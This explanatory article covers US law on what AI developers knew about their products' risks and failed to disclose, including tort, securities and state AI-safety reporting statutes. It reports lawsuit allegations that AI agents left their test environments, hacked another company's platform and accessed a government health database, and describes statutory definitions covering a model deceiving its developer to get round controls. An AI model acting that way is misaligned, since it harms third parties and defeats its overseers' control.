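# Known but undisclosed AI risks: how courts and investors treat what a company knew

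## What does it mean for an AI company to know of a risk and not disclose it?

A company has a known but undisclosed risk when people working for it have learned that its product could cause harm, and the company has not told someone it had a duty to inform. Developers of large AI models learn of such risks mainly by testing. Their staff try to make a model misbehave, record how often they succeed, and publish some of the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and known failures. Some developers also say publicly that AI could lead to catastrophe, meaning mass death or losses greater than any company or insurer could pay.

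Under US law, a company that knows of a danger and doesn't disclose it may be liable, depending on who lacked the information and what happened to them as a result. Knowledge or silence alone is generally not unlawful. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a company adequately disclosed catastrophic AI risk, so lawyers reason from cases about cars, stun guns, banks and surgical gowns.

### Three bodies of law

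Tort law lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Product liability, a branch of tort law, makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products, and a missing warning can itself be a defect. What a company knew before the harm bears on whether it should have warned people, and can also bear on punitive damages, which are added to compensation. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits of this kind in San Francisco against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that the company's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old and to mental-health harm in others.

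Securities law protects people who buy shares. An investor who sues for fraud under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 must show that the defendant made a false or misleading statement or omission about something material (important to a reasonable investor) and that the deception caused a loss. The investor must also prove scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most situations, recklessness about deceiving. Knowledge therefore has a different role here than in tort, because it distinguishes a lie from a mistake.

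The remaining law consists of consumer-protection statutes, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and newer statutes written for AI. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking California's general statute on business conduct. They want a court order rather than damages. Their central claim, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), is that the companies are knowingly building technology with catastrophic risks. The AI-specific statutes, including New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Connecticut's SB 5, require large developers to document certain dangers and report them, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

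### Five states of knowledge

"The company knew" can describe quite different situations. The clearest case is a measured risk, where a test has produced a result and someone has recorded it. People can still dispute what the result means, since a failure that testers provoke in a laboratory may be rare in ordinary use.

A suspected risk is one that staff have reason to expect but have not observed or counted. AI developers have many of these. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work, cannot fully predict their outputs, and probably nobody will ever solve these problems perfectly. In a lawsuit, a defendant could say that a general concern like this gives a company nothing specific to warn about. A plaintiff could answer that the unpredictability is itself the danger, and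 that the company knew of it.

If a reasonable test would have revealed a risk, the law treats the company as knowing about it, even if nobody there had noticed it. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. According to the law review article *Who Knew?*, in all but a handful of states a claim for failure to warn succeeds only if the hazard was known or knowable when the manufacturer made the product. Litigants then argue over which tests were reasonable at the time.

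Unknowable risks fall beyond that line. The same article describes how the family of a Mr. Rosa sued the manufacturer of a Taser stun gun after he died. His death was later linked to metabolic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the muscles that makes cardiac arrest more likely. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the risk of acidosis from the weapon was not knowable when it was made, so the company was not liable.

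Finally, a company may learn of a danger after release. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law that judges need not follow, has included a duty to warn after sale since 1998. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) discusses a ruling on General Motors in which the judge saw evidence that the reorganized company had "actual knowledge" of an ignition-switch defect when it acquired the old company's assets. Not every state recognizes this duty. Before one trial, the federal trial court in New Hampshire ordered briefing on whether the state would recognize it.

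Late warnings also raise practical problems. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* notes that a manufacturer may not know who bought the product, or may have lost track of it after a resale. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers has less trouble with this than a carmaker, because it can reach its account holders and change the product overnight, but a developer that has released a model for anyone to download has more. It can also be unclear when "release" happened. Ball notes that developers alter their models almost weekly, so a company may learn of a danger after the first release but before the latest update.

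One risk can pass through several of these states within days. The plaintiffs in the California suit say that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environments and hacked another company's platform. They say OpenAI did not discover this until days later. If so, the company may have had no actual knowledge of the attack while it was happening. To hold it responsible for those days, a plaintiff would have to argue that proper monitoring would have revealed the attack.

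### Undisclosed to whom?

A company rarely keeps a risk from everyone. More often it tells one audience and not another.

A developer about to sell shares might warn investors that its agents may damage other people's computer systems, but show customers no such warning when they switch an agent on. A shareholder would then struggle to argue that the company had hidden the danger. An injured customer could still claim failure to warn, and could offer the investor document as evidence that the company knew. This has some practical importance because of Anthropic's registration statement, the filing a company makes before its first public share sale.

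Companies give other information to regulators in confidence. According to Pao, Brien and Quinn's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), from January 1, 2027 the RAISE Act will require large developers to give New York confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. (California allows 15 days for critical incidents.) If a danger appears only in a confidential summary, the company has disclosed it to the state but to no one else.

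Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm, expect plaintiffs to compare these records with what companies say in public. They cite the precedent of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it was required to give federal and state authorities the full account. The public got that account only after California's motor-vehicle department had suspended the company's permit. When investors sued, the judge compared the public statements with the regulatory record and found that they differed enough for parts of the case to proceed, though the court later dismissed the claims against General Motors itself. The same comparison seems likely to apply to AI incident reports, but the RAISE Act's reporting rules are not yet in force and the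 prediction remains untested.

A company can also disclose a risk in general terms but say little about particular incidents. Developers warn, for example, that agents may behave in unintended ways. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that the details came out late and piecemeal, with reports emerging after the July attack that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other cases. The complaint's examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are allegations, and delay can be innocent, since a company cannot disclose an incident that its staff have not found. Once they have found it, a warning that such things "may" happen becomes harder to defend, because an accurate statement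 can still mislead by what it leaves out.

### How a company comes to know something

A company has no mind of its own, so judges need a rule about whose knowledge counts as the company's. They begin with imputation, a doctrine under which a company bears the legal consequences of facts its employees and other agents know, if those facts matter to their duties. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of an art collector whose agent buys land for her. The agent learns that a third person has an unrecorded claim on the land and does not tell her. The collector takes the land subject to that claim, as if she had known. DeMott justifies the rule on the basis of incentives, since agents may keep quiet about facts they think their principal would rather not hear.

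For many purposes, a company can gain knowledge of a danger on the day an engineer whose job is to test the model finds it, even if no executive opens the report. It is harder to say what the company knows when no single employee knows enough. For example, one team may know that an agent can get out of its test environment, and another may know that customers are connecting it to their payment systems, but no one has put the two facts together.

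The leading case for combining what different employees know is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not file the reports that federal rules required. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew everything. The prosecution did not depend entirely on this theory. A former teller testified that a head teller had known the withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately left one unreported because the man was "a good customer".

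The D.C. Circuit (2010) took the opposite view in a case about SAIC, a contractor that the government accused of concealing conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The trial judge had let the jury combine what all the employees knew. The appeals court held that this was an error because it allowed the government to prove guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have spoken to each other. The statute already covered companies that deliberately avoided the truth or recklessly disregarded it, and the court saw no justification for going further. It also repeated an earlier distinction that a company answers for its employees' negligence, but several negligent acts do not add up to an intent to do wrong.

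That distinction explains much of the disagreement. Knowledge scattered across a company is better evidence that the company was careless than that it lied. But the distinction is not always clear. The bank's offense required willfulness, and the First Circuit allowed the jury to find it from the bank's "flagrant indifference" to its duties.

*Jackson v. Abernathy*, available on FindLaw, shows that a shareholder's suit can fail even when employees knew of the problem. Two medical suppliers, Kimberly-Clark and Avanos, had sold surgical gowns as meeting the highest standard of protection. In a California consumer case, three employees testified that the gowns' compliance problems were well known inside the companies, and the jury found that the companies had intentionally misled consumers. In May 2020 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, nevertheless refused to revive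 a shareholder's suit over the same gowns, because the shareholder had shown no "connective tissue" between the employees who knew and the statements to investors. The employees' efforts to raise the alarm also counted against the claim, since people who report a problem are unlikely to be trying to hide it. An AI safety researcher who warns colleagues about a model would be in much the same position.

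Courts differ on how closely the person who knew must be connected to the company's statement. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Ansfield et al. v. Omnicare et al* (2014), the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits look to the officials who made or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it. The Seventh Circuit would sometimes infer corporate intent without identifying a responsible individual. For example, if General Motors announced that it had sold one million SUVs when it had sold none, someone senior must have known. The Sixth Circuit had once counted a chief executive's knowledge without any allegation linking that executive to the false statement. It now uses a list of relevant people, starting with the individual who made the statement, as Burr & Forman's *Sixth Circuit Narrows Collective-Knowledge For PSLRA Scienter* explains. In a law review note, Immer favors extending this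 approach because it lets judges consider the states of mind of key decision-makers together.

Omnicare, a healthcare company, is also a close parallel to an AI developer with a safety team. Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees' Knowledge to Corporation* reports that the people who knew of the problem were internal audit and compliance staff. Connecticut's new statute may help what such staff know reach the people who speak to investors. Pao and colleagues report that it requires large developers to send their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymized internal reports about catastrophic risk. If an executive received the summary and then gave investors a more favorable account, it would be much easier to show that the executive knew of the risks.

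### How a civil case runs

Many of the AI cases are at an early stage, and how far anyone can rely on the facts in a case depends on its stage. A case opens with a complaint, which is the plaintiff's account of events. In federal court, the defendant may respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge deciding that motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so a company that loses the motion has not been found to have known anything. Investors alleging fraud must also allege facts that make an inference of scienter at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. State courts follow broadly similar steps under their own rules.

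The next stage is discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Internal test results and messages usually come out at this stage, but not necessarily in public. According to the guide for journalists from U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, reporters have no right to attend this questioning, and the evidence exchanged is not part of the trial record. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that no factual dispute requires one.

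The vast majority of civil cases end before trial, many by settlement, and the terms often stay private. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has settled. Such a settlement does not establish what the company knew. If a case reaches trial, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*), a much lower standard than in a criminal prosecution.

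The Cruise litigation shows how long such cases can take. Investors sued in December 2023, and in March 2025 the court let key claims proceed. In February 2026 it reconsidered and dismissed the remaining claims against General Motors and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by Paul, Weiss, the company's lawyers. Law360's docket page for *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023) shows that in June 2026, two and a half years after the complaint, investors asked for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other shareholders.

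## What records show what a company knew, and can plaintiffs obtain them?

Lawyers usually use a company's own records to prove what it knew. AI developers keep many, because testing and monitoring produce data automatically and several states now require written reports. A plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can normally obtain most of these records, but they vary widely in what they prove.

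### What each record can prove

System cards are public, and they are good evidence that the developer knew of the failures they describe by the date of publication. A card can also help the defense, because it is hard to argue that a company concealed what it published, although a court might still ask whether ordinary users would have seen it. The evaluation results behind the card usually contain more information, as do reports from red teams, the people a developer asks to attack a model to find its weaknesses. These records may include how many attempts succeeded, which prompts worked, and which failures the company thought too minor to publish.

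A safety framework is a developer's written plan for managing severe risks, including which test results would call for extra precautions. It is evidence of what the company considered dangerous. If a model produced one of those results and the company released it without the promised precautions, a plaintiff could point out that the company broke its own rules and would rely less on expert opinion about what was reasonable.

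Incident logs and flagged conversations are most useful for establishing dates and for cases about individual victims. Many developers run automatic filters over what users write. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's moderation tool, which sorts text into categories and attaches a confidence score to each. If such a filter repeatedly flagged one user's messages about suicide, that user's family could argue that the company had notice of the danger to them. A plaintiff can also offer evidence of incidents involving other people. Courts require these incidents to be substantially similar to the plaintiff's own, though many relax the requirement when the plaintiff is showing notice rather than proving a defect.

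Test data alone may not show whether anyone with authority looked at it. Internal messages can show that a manager read a result, understood it and released the model anyway. This evidence matters most for punitive damages and scienter. A resignation letter can serve the same purpose if it identifies a test, a date and the person who received the warning, but it proves much less if it only expresses lost confidence in the company's leadership.

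Executives' public estimates of the chance of disaster are the easiest evidence to find and, in an ordinary injury case, probably the least useful.

### A general hazard or a specific defect

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is evidence that they took a general hazard seriously, but not that anyone knew a particular chatbot would encourage a teenager to self-harm or a particular agent would delete a customer's files. A failure-to-warn claim requires that the company knew, or should have known, of the danger that caused the injury. A judge can also exclude an executive's extinction estimate under Federal Rule of Evidence 403 if the risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs the estimate's value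 as evidence.

Suppose instead that a test report records a model giving dangerous advice in 12 of 200 long conversations about self-harm. The report identifies the product, the failure and the conditions, and the company could have acted on it by changing the model or warning users. A court could also use it as a starting point for applying Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. An expert would still have to estimate how often the advice leads to harm, because the 6 percent is a rate of failure, not of injury. An executive's estimate of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe includes a probability and an enormous loss, but it doesn't concern the harm the plaintiff suffered, and it identifies no precaution the company could have taken.

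Much of what developers know lies between these two examples. Mukherjee and Chang cite 2023 research finding that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, still worked on models that had been extensively red-teamed. A developer aware of this knows that its safeguards will fail for some users, though not which prompt will succeed. A plaintiff could fairly argue that such a developer should have tested more or added a second safeguard. General warnings can also support this argument, since an executive who has called the technology dangerous will find it hard to explain why the company did little testing.

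The Cruise securities litigation is a loose parallel. Pao and colleagues report that, at an early stage, the judge let investors challenge the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term with an engineering definition, but not the looser phrase "fully driverless".

### How the records reach a court

An injured plaintiff can use discovery to request test results, messages and logs that the developer never published, as long as they are relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case. Shareholders have a harder time because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally halts discovery in their cases until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. They must therefore build their allegations of scienter from public documents, leaks and former employees. Regulators can demand records without suing. In September 2025, according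 to Pao and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission used its compulsory powers to ask makers of companion chatbots what they had told users and parents about negative effects.

A plaintiff who obtains a record must still get it admitted as evidence. The hearsay rule normally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts a defendant's own statements when the plaintiff offers them, including what employees said about matters within their jobs while still employed. An engineer's message about a failed safety test would normally qualify, and a resignation letter might too if the engineer sent it before leaving. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, criticized the company's safety culture in a public post in May 2024, the day after he left. That post would probably not qualify for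 the exemption, although a plaintiff could still call Leike as a witness. A user's complaint that a model is dangerous is easier to admit, because the plaintiff can offer it to show that the company was warned, whether or not the user was right.

If a developer adds a safeguard after an injury, Rule 407 prevents the plaintiff from using the change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. The plaintiff can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that the safeguard was feasible if the company disputes this. The rule does not cover a safeguard added after release but before the plaintiff's injury, which matters for products that change almost weekly. Many courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident and exclude only the changes that followed. State rules can differ. The California Supreme Court held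 in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict product liability, which could matter for AI cases in California state courts.

Companies can withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice, and documents they prepared because they expected litigation. They cannot withhold the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer who has told a lawyer about a failed test must still answer questions about the test. Routine safety evaluations are unlikely to be protected, because a developer would run them even if it didn't expect litigation. A federal court used similar reasoning in 2020 when it ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the consultant had worked at the direction of the bank's lawyers.

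Companies can rarely block discovery altogether by claiming trade secrecy. Judges usually issue a protective order limiting who may see the material, sometimes to outside lawyers and experts. The plaintiff's side then gets the records, but the public, investors and other victims may not.

A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects litigation. If it loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable care, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) allows the judge to order whatever is needed to cure the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable or deciding the case against the company, require a finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. These duties can be heavy for AI developers. In a copyright case by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI,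 a magistrate judge in May 2025 ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. A later order required it to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. An injury plaintiff may also need the exact version of the model that the victim used, which the developer may have since replaced.

### The reports that states now require

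Three states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to record certain risks and incidents. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois law is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

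| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (audits from 2028) |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Can the public request the reports from the state? | No | No | No |
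| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, with its own rules for lawsuits | None | Yes, alongside the state's general Whistleblower Act |

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. The term includes death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or by loss of control over a model. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the events people sue over will therefore never appear in these reports. For example, an agent could break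 into another company's computers without triggering a report if it injured nobody, caused limited damage and did not deceive its developer.

When a developer must report an incident, the filing could help establish when it knew about it. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer that files on a Friday implies that it lacked those facts before Tuesday, and a plaintiff with internal messages from the previous week could challenge that.

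The laws also require companies to keep evidence they might otherwise discard. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. In Illinois, outside auditors will have access to the unredacted documents. The auditors must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer will publish a redacted audit report and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

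The three laws don't give an injured person a new claim, because only the attorneys general can enforce them, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out. But all three preserve existing rights and remedies, so an injured person can still sue for negligence or product liability. The New York act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which suggests that lawmakers expected such suits.

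Whether plaintiffs can use the reports in those suits is less certain. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so a plaintiff cannot request them from the state. But a court can still order the developer to produce its own copy, and none of the three laws makes the reports inadmissible. Federal law, by contrast, keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of suits for damages. The lack of a similar provision in these laws suggests that plaintiffs can obtain AI incident reports through discovery. A developer could still argue that disclosure would defeat the purpose of confidential reporting, and no court appears to have decided the question. In Illinois, a plaintiff might also subpoena the auditor, since the law exempts an auditor's working papers only if they come into the state's possession.

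### What whistleblowers can disclose

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law does not list journalists, investors or injured people's lawyers. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The catastrophic-risk standard does not fit every safety concern, so an engineer worried about a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

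An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee proves that their report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The judge can award attorney's fees and block the retaliation while the case continues.

The California Legislature also required large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not see reports that accuse them. The rule resembles Connecticut's and could have the same effect on later litigation.

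Illinois lawmakers copied most of this, including the quarterly reports to directors, but left out California's provisions on attorney's fees and the burden of proof. Their bill instead amends the state's Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). New York employees will have to rely on the state's general labor law.

### Are a model's logs the modern internal memo?

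Memos and internal studies have often been the evidence of what a manufacturer knew. Mukherjee, of the firm Avyayam Holdings, and Chang, a marketing professor, argue that an AI system's logs and automatic risk assessments are the modern equivalent. They cite *Toole v. Baxter Healthcare* (2000), in which a federal appeals court accepted a manufacturer's internal study of breast-implant risks as evidence of notice. They also cite a 2001 ruling about oil companies whose internal documents acknowledged the risk of contamination from a gasoline additive. The oil ruling is weaker support because the judge was deciding a motion to dismiss and had to assume the allegations were true.

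Mukherjee and Chang note that an AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so a developer can say it did not foresee a particular act. But the system may have estimated the likely results before acting, or a filter may have scored the risk, and a record of this may survive. If the logs contain a prediction that a conversational strategy was likely to cause emotional distress, they argue, the developer cannot call the distress unforeseeable. They compare it to a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect. They also cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a court held tugboat owners responsible for not equipping their boats with radios that could have received storm warnings. They suggest that a developer is in a worse position because it already has the warnings. On this view, the better a system predicts harm, the more its developer must do about it, which could discourage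 careful logging.

Some logs, such as alerts that a filter sends to a safety team, are much like memos in someone's inbox. Even if nobody opens the alerts, a company that builds a warning system and ignores the warnings looks careless, and constructive knowledge (what the company should have known) can be enough for negligence or failure to warn.

Logs are weaker evidence than memos of what anyone knew. The author of a memo is usually an employee, whose knowledge a court can impute to the company. As Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge, an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense, so a court could not attribute a model's "knowledge" to the developer in the same way. In the Cruise accident they describe, the car's sensors detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over while she was trapped underneath. The sensor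 data alone does not show that anyone at Cruise knew where she was.

The number of alerts is also a problem for plaintiffs. If a filter checked 100 million conversations a day and flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 100,000 alerts a day to review, many of them false. A plaintiff who picks out the alert that preceded a death has the benefit of hindsight. To show that the company should have acted on it, the plaintiff would need evidence of how accurate such alerts usually were and what staff did about similar ones.

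Mukherjee and Chang extend the argument to the information in a model's training data, which they call "embedded knowledge". They say that a developer who trains a model on material describing known risks cannot later claim ignorance of them, although they accept that courts have yet to work out the limits. Taken literally, their argument would treat a developer as knowing about nearly every hazard described online. That seems too broad to be useful, and training data would rarely show that the developer knew of a specific defect.

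Plaintiffs may find it easier to get logs admitted than to persuade a jury of what they mean. The hearsay rule concerns statements by people, so many courts do not apply it to purely automatic output. The plaintiff must still authenticate a log, for example by showing that the system that produced it gives accurate results. Authentication is likely to be easier for a time stamp or an access record than for a model's written explanation of its own behavior, which may be wrong.

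Mukherjee and Chang reject strict liability for developers, and under their framework a plaintiff would still have to prove causation and damages. Developers could also use logs in their defense, to show that staff responded promptly to an alert, that nothing in the system's own assessments pointed to the harm, or that the user had deliberately bypassed a well-designed safeguard.

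## How does prior knowledge change a product-liability claim?

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot before launch and finds that it encourages self-harm in 4 of 10,000 long conversations. The company releases the chatbot without telling anyone about the result. A user later dies by suicide after weeks of long conversations with it, and the family sues. In most US states the family could claim that the company was negligent, that the chatbot's design was defective, and that the company failed to warn of the danger. (Some developers argue that a chatbot's output is speech rather than a product. The example assumes that it is a product.)

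### Negligence

A negligence claim is about the company's conduct. The family must show that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken, given what it knew or should have known, and that this caused the death. The test result makes it hard for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

An expert could also use the result in Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If users hold a million long conversations a month, the chatbot would encourage self-harm in about 400 of them. If one in 1,000 of those leads to a death or serious injury, there would be about five a year. If a court values each at $10 million, the expected loss is roughly $50 million a year, and a safeguard that prevented half of it would be worth adding if it cost less than about $25 million a year.

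The company's experts would dispute these inputs. Nobody has measured how often such a reply leads to an injury. Four failures are also too few for a precise estimate, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 in 10,000. The company might also show that it studied the result and had good reasons to think its other safeguards were enough. Releasing a product with a known risk is not automatically negligent, since every carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash.

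### Defective design

In a design claim under strict liability, the court looks at the product rather than at how carefully the company behaved. The California Supreme Court set out two tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, regardless of what the company knew. In the same court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), Justice Broussard's concurrence cited the case of a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from ordinary tampon use. Because she relied only on this test, the trial judge could refuse to tell the jury that manufacturers need not warn of unknowable dangers.

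The family would argue that nobody expects a chatbot to encourage suicide. The company could reply that the test is meant for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, as the same court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). It could add that few people have settled expectations about chatbot conversations that last for weeks.

California's other test weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and requires the manufacturer to justify the design. Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability instead requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. A risk can be foreseeable even if nobody at the company foresaw it, so the plaintiff does not need to prove that the company knew about it.

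Internal tests can still decide such a claim because they compare one design with another. If engineers repeated the 10,000 conversations on a version that steered users toward crisis help, and it failed only once, the family could point to an alternative the company had already built. The company might answer that the difference between four failures and one could be due to chance, or that the safer version also cut off people who only wanted to talk about grief.

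### Failure to warn

Under section 2(c) of the Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The test report would largely settle whether the risk was foreseeable. The rest of the definition is vaguer and has long troubled courts, according to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship. Two law professors who drafted the Restatement, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, now want plaintiffs to identify a "reasonable alternative warning", much as they identify an alternative design. The family in the example might propose a notice that the chatbot has sometimes encouraged self-harm in long conversations, shown to parents at sign-up and to users after an hour of chatting.

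The company could argue that a failure rate of 0.04 percent is too low to need a warning. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out that warnings are very cheap, so omitting one can look negligent even if it would have prevented only a modest number of injuries. But too many warnings confuse people or lead them to stop reading. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to require its strongest warning on antidepressants for young people, after trials in which about 4 percent of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent on a placebo. The chatbot's rate is far lower, and it measures bad replies rather than effects on people. Still, the possible harm is death and the number of users may be very large, so a jury could reasonably find that the company should have warned users.

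### When nobody could have known

Courts have disagreed about whether manufacturers are liable for failing to warn of dangers that none of them could have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 1982), workers and their survivors sued asbestos companies over exposure dating back perhaps to the 1930s. The companies said that until the 1960s, doctors thought the danger was limited to workers in asbestos textile mills, who breathed much more dust. The court assumed this was true and still rejected the defense. It reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, which can be unsafe without a warning even if nobody could have known that one was needed.

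The court also had practical reasons. Manufacturers can insure against unknown hazards and spread the cost through their prices, while an injured worker bears it alone. Scientific knowledge at a given time depends partly on how much the industry has spent on safety research, so excusing ignorance could reward companies that had not looked for hazards. The court doubted, too, that juries could work out what a scientist might have discovered decades earlier. The argument about research seems especially relevant to AI, because developers have much better access to their own models than outside scientists have.

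The California Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson*. Carl Anderson, an electrician at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, said that asbestos had damaged his lungs. The court allowed manufacturers to present evidence that a risk was neither known nor knowable when they made or distributed the product. Justice Panelli asked, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" He thought a stricter rule would turn manufacturers into insurers of their products. He also observed that if any warning were enough to avoid liability, companies could protect themselves with warnings too broad to be useful. A banner telling users that "AI can make mistakes" is close to the kind of warning he described.

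Strict liability still reaches further than negligence under *Anderson*, because the court measures knowability by the best scientific knowledge available and does not ask whether the company's decision not to warn was reasonable. Suppose the developer's own test had found no failures, but outside researchers had already established that the chatbot encouraged self-harm. The developer might defeat a negligence claim by showing it reasonably relied on its own test, but it could still be strictly liable for failing to warn. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the distinction often made little difference, because both claims require actual or constructive knowledge.

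New Jersey has since narrowed its rule. In *Feldman v Lederle* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that discolored a child's teeth, the New Jersey Supreme Court limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. Drug makers could again argue that a danger was unknowable, but they had to prove it. A 1987 state statute then defined an adequate warning as one that a reasonably prudent person would have given. The court still follows *Beshada* in asbestos cases, as it did in *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc* (2020). A family suing an AI developer could not count on a court applying *Beshada*, even in New Jersey.

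### Learning of the danger after release

Now suppose the company runs its test three months after launch. Section 10 of the Restatement requires a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would give one, and sets four conditions:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
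- the seller can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Since a chatbot developer can usually reach its account holders, the main dispute would be whether 4 in 10,000 is a "substantial" risk. Section 11 imposes no duty to recall a product unless a law or regulator requires it, though a seller that starts a recall can be liable for carrying it out carelessly. That limit makes more sense for cars, which are expensive to find and repair, than for a hosted chatbot.

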